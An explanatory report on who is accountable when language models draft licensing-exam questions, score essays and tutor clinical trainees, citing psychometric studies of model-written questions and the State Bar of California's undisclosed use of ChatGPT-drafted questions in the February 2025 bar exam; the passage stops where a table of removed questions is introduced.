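# Accountability for Language Models in Licensing, Certification and Clinical Training

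## What accountability means and where language models enter exams and training

In most countries people need a licence to practise medicine, nursing or law, and they usually have to pass an exam to get one. A licence is one kind of credential, or proof that a person is competent to do something. The organisation that decides who gets a credential is called a certifying body, or a licensing body if the law makes the credential compulsory. Traditionally, members of the profession have written the exam questions, other members have checked them, and statisticians have analysed candidates' answers. Medical and nursing schools use teachers, textbooks and actors who play patients to prepare people for the exam and the job.

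Certifying bodies and schools now use large language models for parts of their exams and training. These models are programs, such as ChatGPT, that produce text by predicting the next word from patterns in a large body of writing. The best documented case in a licensing exam is the California bar exam of February 2025. The text these models produce reads well whether or not it is correct. When a question, a score or a piece of teaching is wrong, someone may lose a career or receive bad care, and it is often unclear who is accountable.

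### Accountability, blame and liability

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the government of the European Union. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a disciplinary tribunal or a single superior.

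Being held to account differs from supplying information because consequences may follow. These can be informal, and the forum can leave them to someone else, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament decides whether to act. By this test, a certifying body that posts a technical report on its website has been transparent, which helps, but it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular forum has to read the report or can demand a reply. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. A rule that staff must get approval before using a model is control, because it directs their conduct in advance. Accountability comes afterwards, although people who expect questions tend to behave differently beforehand.

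*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists what the definition leaves open: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. An invented case shows why these are hard to specify. A nursing exam question describes a patient on warfarin, a drug that thins the blood, and candidates must pick the finding a nurse should report first. The intended answer is black, tarry stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. A language model supplied one of the supposedly wrong options, "sudden severe headache", which can mean bleeding in the brain in a patient on warfarin. The reviewer did not notice that the question therefore has two defensible answers.

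The employee who prompted the model, the reviewer, and whoever decided to use a model are all causally responsible here. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes contributing to an outcome from accountability, which means having to answer for it or face sanctions. Moral blame requires fault as well as causation. If the reviewer had three hundred questions to check in an afternoon, much of the fault may lie with the person who set the schedule. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it does not always depend on fault.

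The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the example of a lorry driver to distinguish these notions. The driver runs over a child through bad luck, not carelessness. Nobody should blame the driver, but the parents may ask for an explanation, and the driver owes them one because driving carries an obligation to guard against that harm. Similarly, a certifying body may have run every check and still owe an explanation to the candidates who chose "headache". Under strict liability, by contrast, proof of care would not be a defence. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, complain that writers on language models routinely treat accountability and liability as the same thing.

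### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Identifying the actor is difficult when an organisation did the harm. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to respond. It can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it likes, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Courts and auditors often take the first course, and disciplinary tribunals the last. Thompson objects to pursuing only the organisation, since its members then all share the blame equally or all escape it. It helps to describe the failure narrowly, as "nobody checked the wrong options against the right one" rather than "the exam was unfair", because the narrower failure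 can probably be traced to someone. Thompson would also appoint named overseers in advance, so that investigators later know whom to ask. Language models add a new kind of contributor because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, people build systems on general-purpose models that many others made without that particular use in mind.

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Ordinarily, a machine's operator is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This rule is fair because each party controls its own share. The rule fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do, and people cannot justly be held responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which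 seemed unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The responsibility gap in its strict form looks avoidable for exam questions, provided human experts really check them and take responsibility for them. Matthias dismissed this remedy in a footnote, using the example of a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If an expert were available, nobody would need the program. Certifying bodies, however, do have experts available, and months in which to consult them. The gap is more plausible for a tutoring program that replies to a student at midnight, when there is probably no expert available to check the reply.

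Other philosophers doubt the diagnosis. Kiener argues that AI makes many people answerable, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four gaps, of which Matthias had described only the gap in blame. Their public accountability gap seems to fit licensing best. It arises when officials shift discretion to technical specialists, often in private companies, whose work the public finds harder to scrutinise. This can happen even with software that does not learn.

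### The life of an exam question

The warfarin question would normally pass through a long series of checks, starting before anyone writes it. For the NCLEX, the exam for nursing licences in the United States, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) surveys what nurses actually do. According to NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*, the survey takes place in April of the first year, an exam committee drafts a plan of the exam's content by October, nursing regulators comment, and NCSBN's Delegate Assembly considers the plan for approval. The cycle takes three years. GAPNA, an association of nurses who specialise in the care of older people, describes a five-year cycle for certification in which each question links directly to a task in the survey. The warfarin question might link to recognising complications of medication.

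A practising nurse then drafts the question and different nurses review it; NCSBN's *The NCLEX & REx-PN Depend on You* advertises the two roles separately. NCSBN's *InFocus Winter 2018* describes hundreds of these volunteers travelling to Chicago each year for panels of three to five days. In medicine, staff at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) train the committees that write questions. Committee members then check each question for relevance, clarity and fairness, sometimes in several rounds, according to NBME (2026). Reviewers should notice the headache at this stage.

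If nobody does, pretesting offers another chance. Certifying bodies put new questions into real exams without counting them. USMLE (2021), the programme that runs the US medical licensing exam, says that every question goes through this before it counts. Psychometricians, specialists in measuring knowledge and skill, then check the answers for, among other things, discrimination, which here means how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, not unfair treatment. On the warfarin question, the strong candidates would probably split between stools and headache, which would be a warning if the sample were large enough to show it. Anne Wendt, as director of the NCLEX department, told the trade site Nurse.com for its article *Who writes the NCLEX* that at least 400 first-time candidates educated in the US try each new question. Staff also review any question on which a minority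 group does markedly differently, though Wendt added that they often find the question appropriate.

Once a question counts toward the score, a computer compares each answer with the key, and the certifying body applies a passing standard it has set with expert advice. The NCLEX is adaptive, meaning the computer chooses the next question based on the answers so far, so a flawed question can affect both the candidate's score and which questions come next. Committees review questions periodically and eventually retire them, according to NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026).

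An appeal is the last check and generally a weak one. Procedures vary, but a common one is a recheck, in which staff confirm that the computer recorded and added up the answers correctly. This doesn't catch an error in the answer key. Certifying bodies also reuse questions and guard them closely, so a candidate who remembers hesitating between stools and headache may have no way to look at the question again.

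### Where a language model can enter

The most obvious use of language models in exams is drafting questions. Researchers tried this with early models in the 2010s, but the models were small and hard to use, and few organisations adopted them. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy now recommends using models for parts of the job. Its *Next-Gen Credentialing AI, Human Oversight, and Content Creation*, based on a 2025 meeting, suggests that an expert write the question and the correct answer, then use a model to propose wrong options or explanations, or to label the question by diagnosis or topic. That is a sensible division of labour, but it is also how the warfarin question went wrong. Checking that a wrong option is actually wrong takes as much clinical knowledge as writing the correct answer.

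A certifying body can also use a model to score written answers. Staff give the model a marking guide and perhaps some essays that human examiners have already graded, and the model returns a score for each new essay. Each score is a judgement about one person. Pretesting can show how well the model's scores match those of human examiners on average, but not whether a particular essay received the right score. Chatbots that answer candidates' questions about deadlines, identity documents or extra time for a disability can also cause harm, although they seem less risky. A candidate who relies on a wrong date may miss the exam, and no examiner will see the exchange.

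In training, teachers can set up a tutor that draws on material they have approved. FSBPT gives the example of a course on the heart and lungs. The instructor checks the copyright on textbook chapters, case studies and lab handouts, then uploads them, and students ask questions of a model confined to that content. The model is less likely to invent answers but still can, and students are poorly placed to notice because, in the article's words, they often "don't know what they don't know". Teachers can also program a simulated patient with a medical history and an emotional state, so that students can practise taking a history or showing empathy.

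Models can also grade students. A model reads the transcript of a student's encounter with a real or simulated patient and marks whether the student asked about allergies or explained the risks. If a school uses models both to play the patient and to grade the conversation, a mistake by the first can lead to a mistake by the second. For example, the simulated patient might give an inconsistent history, and the student might lose marks for misreading it.

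The chance to catch an error shrinks as this list goes on. Reviewers can take months to check an exam question, and days to check a score if the certifying body is willing to delay results. The tutor and the simulated patient reply in seconds, so a teacher can check the set-up beforehand and a sample of conversations afterwards, but not each reply before the student reads it. FSBPT would experiment first with low-stakes practice exercises, which makes sense for fairness between candidates because little depends on any one result, but is less reassuring about what students learn from the exercises.

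### Who can see and control what

*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Akgün and Akgün, 2026) describes the problem in hospitals. The developer never saw the patient, the clinician may not understand how the model reached its output, and the hospital may lack the expertise to evaluate the system it bought. Exams and training involve a longer chain of parties, and the table gives each party's usual position in it.

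| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trains and supplies the model | The training data and its own tests, but seldom the exam | The model's general behaviour and the timing of new versions |
| Vendor, a contractor for questions, scoring or software | The instructions to the model, the raw output and its own edits | Which model to use, and for which task |
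| Certifying body or school | The contract, the finished content and the results | Whether to use a model, what counts and who passes |
| Reviewer | The question or score on the screen, perhaps not its origin | Approval, changes or rejection, in the time available |
| Accreditor, which checks certifying bodies and schools against published standards | Mostly the documents they submit | Whether to grant or withdraw accreditation |
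| Legislature or court | What hearings, audits and lawsuits bring out | Laws, budgets, orders and damages |
| Candidate or trainee | The question on the day, and the result | A complaint, an appeal or a lawsuit |
| Patient or client | The practitioner's licence | Sometimes the choice of practitioner, and a complaint afterwards |

The parties near the top of the table have detailed knowledge of the output, while those at the bottom bear most of the harm. Only the certifying body or school deals directly with both. It can require the vendor by contract to keep records, and it can tell candidates what happened. Akgün and Akgün propose that institutions assign every task, such as checking outputs or keeping the record, to a named owner before they switch a system on. They concede that commercial interests may not allow the degree of cooperation this assumes.

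### Two kinds of victim

Suppose an exam has 100 scored questions and a pass mark of 70, and the answer key is wrong for one question. A candidate who deserved exactly 70 and answered that question correctly gets 69 and fails. Another who deserved 69 but chose the wrong answer that the key marks as correct gets 70 and passes. Five such questions can change the result for candidates who deserved anything from 65 to 74. A single flaw can therefore harm the person it wrongly fails and, later, the patients or clients of the person it wrongly passes.

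A certifying body that relies on complaints to find its errors will hear mostly about candidates who were wrongly failed. These candidates know their result, even if not the reason for it, and have a strong motive to complain. Candidates who wrongly passed have no such motive, and patients do not know that an exam question had anything to do with their care. In most cases nobody could show that it did, because years of practice and many other causes lie between the exam and the care.

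It is also unclear who is owed an explanation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an actor owes an account to everyone a faulty system put at risk or only to those it harmed. For the warfarin question, the choice is between writing to everyone who sat the exam and writing only to the few whose result would change.

Teaching errors leave even less evidence. If a tutoring program tells two hundred students that a severe headache in a patient taking warfarin can wait until morning, no score changes. Unless the school has kept the conversations, it may not discover the error until a patient is harmed.

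## What counts as flawed content and how often models produce it

The warfarin question was flawed because two of its answers were defensible. Questions can be flawed in many other ways, and a model may avoid one kind of flaw while producing plenty of another, so no single error rate describes how well it writes exams. Who could have caught a flaw also depends on its kind. It is fair to ask a reviewer why a flaw got through if a competent reviewer would have noticed it by reading the question. Some flaws show up only in candidates' answers, and the person to ask about those is whoever let the question count toward scores before seeing any answers.

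### Flaws on the page

The simplest flaw is a wrong answer key. A reviewer can usually catch this by answering the question before looking at the key. A question with two defensible answers is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to try to defend each option marked wrong. Both flaws seem most likely in questions of judgement, which no textbook settles. *Artificial Professionalism* tested six models on the professional-dilemmas paper that British doctors sit when they apply for specialty training. It warns that a model writing both a dilemma and its answer would be working in the area where it agrees least with the official key.

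Wrong options, which test specialists call distractors, can also be too weak. Specialists usually count a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of candidates choose it. A five-option question with four such distractors effectively has one option. A related flaw is cueing, where something about the correct option gives it away, such as being much longer than the others. To spot cueing, reviewers have to imagine being a candidate who doesn't know the answer, and models are poor at this. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with experts about which questions had negative wording, but not about which had conspicuous correct answers. Using a second model to check the first will therefore catch some flaws and miss others.

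Some biases in exam questions are easier for reviewers to notice than others. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations*, report that when ChatGPT answered Peru's medical licensing exam, it sometimes followed North American treatment protocols that did not suit the country. A question written on the same assumptions would penalise candidates who had learned the local guideline, and a Peruvian doctor reviewing it would probably object. It is much harder to notice wording that makes a question more difficult for one group than for equally able members of another.

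| Flaw | Can a reviewer see it beforehand? | What candidates' answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Usually | Strong candidates choose a different option |
| Two defensible answers | Often, after checking every wrong option | Strong candidates split |
| Implausible wrong options | Partly | Almost nobody chooses them |
| Wrong difficulty | Only roughly | The share who answer correctly |
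| Low or negative discrimination | Hardly at all | Weak candidates do as well as strong ones, or better |
| Bias | Foreign drugs and guidelines, yes; wording, less so | Equally able groups do differently |
| Copied text | Only if the reviewer knows the original, though software can search for it | Little |
| Predictable questions | Only by generating rival questions and comparing them | Little, except perhaps an unexplained rise in correct answers |

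### Difficulty and discrimination

A question's difficulty is the share of candidates who answer it correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Its discrimination is how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A common index of discrimination compares how many candidates in the top 27% and the bottom 27% by total score answered the question correctly.

Suppose 100 people sit an exam, so each group has 27 members. On one question, 20 of the top 27 and 22 of the bottom 27 answer correctly. The index is (20 − 22)/27 = −0.07. The difficulty looks unremarkable, since 42 of these 54 people (78%) were right, but the weaker candidates did slightly better. The warfarin question might give a similar result, because weaker candidates may remember only that the drug causes bleeding in the gut, while some stronger ones also think of the brain and lose the mark.

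Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026) use this index in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, rating values of 0.40 or more as excellent and values from 0 to 0.19 as poor. But a single value from 100 candidates is imprecise. In the example above, the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to +0.15, so the result is a good reason to reread the question but weak evidence that it is defective. With 400 candidates, the minimum for a new NCLEX question, the margin would be half as wide.

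Experts are not good at predicting these numbers. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members estimated how a borderline candidate would do on each question of the same exam, and their average estimates ranged from 59% to 81%. Software has not done well either. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the best entry in a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of medical questions from their text had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect.

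Discrimination is probably even harder to predict. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a study of reading tests, points out that a hard question doesn't necessarily separate strong students from weak ones. It also notes that when researchers have had models pose as students, their mistakes have not matched those of real students. For now, a certifying body that wants to know how well a question discriminates has to try it on candidates.

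### Model-written questions in a Swiss specialty exam

Most studies of model-written questions use mock exams. But for *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) put some into the Swiss national exam in gynaecology and obstetrics, which 304 doctors sat. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact error rates are out of date. The study is still valuable because it follows the questions from first draft to final result.

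Staff generated 90 draft questions and rejected half at the first screening, sometimes for more than one reason. They judged 27 to be too simple and found structural faults, such as cueing or implausible options, in 24. Only 12 had wrong facts, irrelevant content or an unclear case, and seven duplicated existing content. The drafts also covered topics unevenly, with nothing usable on sexual medicine and few adequate questions on emergencies. Reviewers who checked questions one at a time would miss this gap.

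A certifying body that judged a model by the number of corrections its drafts needed would have missed much of this. *Narcissus Meets Icarus*, a 2025 conference presentation on using models to write certification exams, warns that this measure can reward trivial but technically correct questions.

The Swiss review board, whose members did not know which questions came from the model, then approved 23 of the model's remaining 45 questions and 15 of 23 new questions by human experts. The exam committee allowed only 12 model-written questions into the exam and preferred the best ones, so the comparison that follows is somewhat biased in the model's favor.

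On average, 85% of candidates answered the model's questions correctly, against 74% for the new human questions and 69% for older ones from the question bank. Discrimination was about the same for all three. The model's questions were weaker in their wrong options, or distractors. Among candidates at the specialist stage, six of the 11 model-written single-answer questions had no functioning distractor, compared with two of 11 new human questions and five of 56 old ones.

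Replacing 12 bank questions with easy ones in an exam of 120 hardly matters, because it raises the average score by a little under two marks. Replacing 100 would raise it by about 15, and a certifying body that kept its pass mark would then pass many people it would otherwise have failed. It could correct for this by adjusting the pass mark, but only if it knew how easy the questions were.

After the exam, staff dropped five of the 94 human-written bank questions for factual or formal faults, although experts had reviewed all of them and earlier candidates had already answered them. They dropped none of the model's 12. This is weak evidence about which source is safer, since a batch of 12 with the same 5% fault rate would probably contain no faulty questions. But the five dropped questions show that the human process also lets errors through, and a model should be compared with that process.

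### Newer models and conflicting results

Damor and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, in July 2026. They mixed 30 of the model's unedited questions on root canal treatment and related dentistry with 30 by experienced teachers, and gave all of them to 100 dental interns at one Indian college. Two outside experts found no factual errors or unsafe advice in either set. Ten other reviewers tried to tell which questions came from the model and were right about 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

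The interns' answers showed a difference between the two sets of questions. Thirteen of the model's questions were easy, meaning more than 85% of interns answered them correctly, compared with three of the teachers'. Eleven of the model's questions discriminated poorly between stronger and weaker interns, compared with two of the teachers'. Five of the model's questions, and none of the teachers', had only nonfunctional wrong options, which few or no interns chose. These teachers presumably knew what students at such colleges tend to get wrong, and an exam writer for a national board would have less of that advantage. Even so, the gap is large, and expert review had not revealed it.

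*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, 2026) compares 30 questions that ChatGPT-5.1 drafted and doctors edited with 30 that doctors wrote themselves. Seventy-three doctors preparing for Singapore's national family medicine exam answered both sets. The edited questions were not too easy, with an average score of 19.1 out of 30, against 21.1 on the others. But even after editing, they seemed to discriminate less well. Six had negative discrimination, against three of the human questions, and five of those six had at least three distractors that hardly anyone chose.

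The difference in average discrimination narrowly missed the threshold that Sze had set to allow for multiple comparisons. With only 73 candidates, chance alone will give some weak questions negative discrimination, so the six may not all be defective. In practical terms, Sze estimates that an exam would need 116 of the edited model questions, or 48 of the human ones, to rank candidates with reasonable consistency (a reliability of 0.70). The candidates rated the two sets as equally clear and equally relevant to their work.

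Other studies have found no such gap. The largest, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. One instance of the model o3-mini wrote questions from each teacher's course materials and another criticised them, and they repeated this until there were enough good ones. No human edited the questions. Students in 71 classes took these exams, while those in 20 statistics classes answered questions from a standardised test for advanced high school students.

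Isley and colleagues give the probability that a student of ability θ answers a question correctly as 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), where β is the ability at which the student has an even chance and α, the discrimination, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. The average α was 1.3 for the model's questions and 1.2 for the standardised ones, which gives a student one unit of ability above β a 79% chance of answering correctly instead of 77%. The two sets were therefore practically equal in discrimination. The model's questions were again easier, with 60% of answers correct against 39% for the standardised questions.

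This is good evidence that model-written questions can discriminate well, but it doesn't transfer easily to licensing. The researchers did not assign the two kinds of exam at random, and most of the model's exams were in subjects other than statistics. The comparison questions came from a 2012 practice exam, and a model chose which of them suited each class. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* is a smaller study closer to medicine, in which 128 medical students and doctors answered 24 model-written and 24 human questions on radiology and related specialties. After expert review, the two sets did not differ significantly in difficulty or discrimination. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that the model's questions were easier but discriminated similarly.

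Studies may disagree partly because the human-written questions they compare with a model's vary in quality. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* tested a model with extra training on material from the specialty, and found that neither its questions nor the teachers' reliably separated strong students from weak ones. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, tested 25 questions that an older model, a GPT-4 chatbot, had written in March 2024. Three had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger students, compared with none of 25 written by a paediatrician.

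Weak wrong options are a more consistent problem in model-written questions than weak discrimination. This counts against FSBPT's suggestion that a model propose the wrong options for an expert's question, since writing them seems to be what models do worst. The approach could still work if the expert chose selectively from the proposals, for example by asking for ten and keeping the three that real candidates might choose. An expert who accepts the first four will probably get a question that is accurate but too easy.

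### Questions an outsider could reproduce

An otherwise sound exam question is a poor one if candidates have already practised on a very similar question. Traditionally this required a leak. When a language model is used to write exam questions, a candidate or test-preparation company can give the same model the exam's public description and ask for practice questions.

Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, tested how closely questions written from public information resemble those written with confidential exam materials, using the American Board of Family Medicine's exam. They had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 120 questions from public descriptions of what family doctors do. GPT-4o wrote another 40 using the board's confidential writing guidelines, detailed exam plan and sample questions. Two programs trained on medical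 text then converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical questions. They treated 0.65 or more as high similarity.

Average similarity between the public and confidential sets was 0.56 by one program and 0.70 by the other. Of the 12 comparisons, one for each combination of model and topic, three exceeded 0.65 by the first program and nine by the second. These counts come from the paper's tables because its text gives inconsistent totals. The topic mattered far more than the model. Questions about high blood pressure scored between 0.64 and 0.87, and those about vaccination between 0.42 and 0.47. For high blood pressure, the closest match to GPT-4o's confidential questions came from Claude, so a board can't protect itself just by choosing a model that candidates are unlikely to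 use.

These figures do not show that anyone could reproduce the live exam. Models wrote both sets of questions, and the researchers did not compare either set with real exam questions. Any two questions on blood pressure will share many words, so it would help to know how similar two human-written ones are. None of the averages reached 0.90, the researchers' threshold for near-duplicates. The researchers also concede that a candidate who works through thousands of generated questions may simply be studying hard.

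Still, the risk grows with the model's share of the work. Wang and colleagues recommend that experts invent the clinical scenario themselves and use a model only to refine it, and that boards keep practice and exam questions strictly separate. They also want boards to check routinely for similar questions. A board could do this by generating questions from public documents and comparing them with new exam questions before use. Ordinary review would not detect the similarity, because there is nothing wrong with the question itself.

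### Scores for written answers

When a model scores essays, the flaw is in a judgement about one person's work. Some errors are familiar from research on models as judges, which has found, for example, that they tend to favour longer answers. A certifying body can check for this by having human examiners re-mark a sample. A less obvious problem arises where the marking rules leave a point undecided.

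In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models score the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same marking regulation and official answers. On ten of the essays, all 29 scorers gave similar marks. The other five essays answered a question about company directors. Some reached the right conclusion without citing the deciding section of the law. The regulation has no rule for marking such answers. Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

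Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three gave marks between those of the lenient and strict examiners, and one came close to the strict examiner, but not consistently. The pattern held across companies, model sizes and prices. Three leading models agreed with one another more closely (0.77) than the examiners did (0.36), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

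Models score more consistently than human examiners. With human examiners, a candidate's mark could depend heavily, and unfairly, on who marked the paper. But the examiners' disagreement also shows the Bar Council that its regulation has a gap. The models fill the gap in nearly the same way every time, which hides it and lets a rule that nobody adopted decide the marks. That rule may be the wrong one, since the Bar Council might have preferred the strict reading. Choosing the model that agrees best with a panel of examiners does not solve this, because it selects for the majority's view.

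Fifteen essays is a very small sample, and all the disagreement came from one question in an exam with nothing at stake. But the mechanism is plausible for any exam with written answers, and a certifying body can guard against it at little expense. Before using a model, it can have several examiners mark the same essays independently, find where they disagree, and settle the marking rule itself.

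### What stronger models change

Factual errors are the flaw most likely to disappear as models improve. Of GPT-4o's 90 drafts, 12 were inaccurate, irrelevant or unclear, while the dental experts found no factual errors in 30 questions by Claude Sonnet 5. These results fit that expectation, but the comparison is rough because the subjects and reviewers differed, and a model with a true error rate of nearly one in ten could still produce 30 questions without errors.

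It is less clear that discrimination will improve at the same pace. A good distractor is a mistake that real candidates make, and more knowledge of dentistry does not reveal which mistakes are common among interns in a particular country. Certifying bodies have this information in their records of past answers, and Isley and colleagues suggest training models on such data. If questions discriminate weakly because models lack this information, that training would help more than waiting for a stronger model, but the certifying body would have to share closely guarded material with whoever does the training. The alternative view is that better models will infer typical misconceptions from the text they are already trained on. The Singapore results give this view some support, since careful instructions and editing seem to have stopped the questions from being too easy, though not from discriminating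 weakly.

Rarer errors may also be harder to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes mistakes in 20 of 200 draft exam questions. Reviewers see a mistake in about every tenth question, so they stay alert and catch 18. A better model makes only two mistakes in 200 drafts, but reviewers become less alert after a hundred sound questions in a row and catch only one. The model makes 90% fewer mistakes, but the number left in the exam falls only by half, from two to one.

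The errors that survive review will also tend to be in questions that read well. Reviewers used to be able to treat awkward phrasing as a sign that a draft needed care, but the dental reviewers' failure to recognise the model's questions suggests that this sign is disappearing. Pretesting helps because candidates' answers can expose a wrong key however polished the question is, but it fails when the best candidates share the mistake. If a treatment guideline changed last year, and the model, the reviewer and the best candidates all learned the old version, strong candidates will choose the outdated answer and weak ones will not, so the question will appear to discriminate very well between them.

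## The licensing body's responsibility and the California bar exam of February 2025

A licensing body should answer for everything in its exam, including what contractors and language models wrote. The main argument for this rule is that a flawed question harms nobody until the licensing body decides to count it. Candidates also have no contract with the question writers and can't choose a different exam. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) applies the rule to the State Bar of California, which it calls "responsible for defining, reviewing, and accepting the deliverables of its own contractor".

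The rule doesn't specify who inside the licensing body must answer for a decision, or what follows when the people in charge knew nothing about it. Both problems came up in California, where the "licensing body" is several bodies. The state Supreme Court admits lawyers, sets the passing score and must approve significant changes to the exam. The State Bar, a public corporation that the court oversees, runs the exam. Within the State Bar, a Board of Trustees approves contracts, a Committee of Bar Examiners determines the exam's content and format, and an executive director manages the staff, including an admissions office of about 68 people.

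### A late contract and missing topics

In 2024 the State Bar expected the fund that pays for its exams to run out by 2026. It hoped to save money by letting candidates sit the exam at home. It had previously bought its 200 multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not allow remote use of its material, so it needed another supplier.

In January 2024, 13 months before the exam, State Bar staff began looking for a company to write the questions. They received one valid response, from the test-preparation company Kaplan. The Board was due to consider a contract in May, but two days before the meeting NCBE wrote to Kaplan about protecting NCBE's copyright, and Kaplan asked for a delay. The State Bar and Kaplan signed on August 9, which left six months to write and check the questions, a process that can take NCBE up to three years. Kaplan would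 have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam.

The contract called for roughly equal numbers of questions in seven subjects but did not list the topics within them. It also allowed Kaplan to draw on questions from the State Bar's first-year exam, a test for certain law students that covers only contracts, criminal law and torts. Kaplan therefore wrote very few questions in those three subjects. In mid-October staff noticed that the first-year questions omitted half of the criminal law outline, including searches, confessions and the exclusion of evidence, and covered only part of the law of negligence. The State Bar could not leave these topics out of the exam, because it must give two years' notice of any change that would substantially alter how candidates prepare.

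Staff assumed that Kaplan was too busy to fill the gap. On October 30 a program director in the admissions office emailed ACS Ventures, the contractor that analysed the exam's statistics, to ask it to produce the extra questions. ACS had already done this once on a smaller scale. It had recommended trying out 49 questions in an experimental exam in November, but Kaplan's contract covered only 35, so in late September staff asked ACS to write the other 14.

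The deadline for buying NCBE's questions as a fallback passed two days after the October email. The experimental exam, which was supposed to show whether the new questions worked, took place a week later.

According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS wrote prompts for topics that staff had listed, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure. ACS did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Those checks fell to panels of lawyers and law teachers, who did not know where each question came from, and to a single subject-matter expert. These reviewers let many weak questions through. The final exam contained 29 questions drafted by ChatGPT, 117 from Kaplan and 54 from the first-year exam's question bank.

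### Who knew

The director of admissions and the office's special counsel had discussed drafting questions with AI as early as May 2024, when the Kaplan contract was in doubt. The director also received the October 30 email. Neither they nor their staff told the executive director, the Committee or the Board that ACS was writing questions or using AI. No written State Bar rule required them to. When the auditors asked who had made the decision, the analyst who had managed question development said that nobody still at the State Bar could say.

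The Supreme Court had approved a different plan. On October 4, 2024, the State Bar petitioned it to authorise the new exam. The petition described questions from Kaplan, with the first-year questions as source material, and attached Kaplan's contract. The court approved the petition on October 22, and eight days later staff turned to ACS. They had already asked ACS for the 14 trial questions before the State Bar filed the petition, and 11 of those ended up in the February exam. The lawyers who wrote the petition may not have known about that earlier request.

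The California Supreme Court found out about the AI exam questions in April 2025, about two months after the exam. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, the State Bar mentioned AI near the end of a news release about score adjustments. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that the justices had not known about them.

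In Bovens's terms, the admissions office was an actor with at least three forums above it: the Board, the Committee and the court. Each could have demanded an explanation, but none had any reason to, because nobody had told them there was something to explain. Failing to tell them was arguably worse than using ChatGPT, because it removed the chance to correct everything else. Staff recognised the gap in topics on October 16. If they had told the Committee and the Board that day, the State Bar would have had 16 days to switch from the remote exam to an in-person one with questions bought from NCBE.

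The executive director at the time, Leah Wilson, could not have stopped a decision that nobody reported to her. But the State Bar's leaders chose to prepare for six months instead of three years, and they had set no rule for referring such decisions to them. They are therefore partly to blame for not knowing. They would have owed candidates an explanation even if they were blameless, as Kiener's lorry driver owes one to the parents. Wilson also learned that some questions contained typing errors when she "saw it on Reddit", according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025).

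The case also resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, although fairly few people were involved. An email requesting the questions exists, but there is no record of anyone deciding that the psychometric contractor should write them with a chatbot. Thompson's remedy would have required one named person to approve any change in where questions came from.

### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS calculated the share of candidates who answered each question correctly, the question's discrimination, and whether at least three of its four options were each chosen by at least 5% of candidates. It flagged 40 of the 200 questions for falling outside its targets. The State Bar removed 29 questions from scoring, some flagged and some not. The counts in the table come from the California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026).

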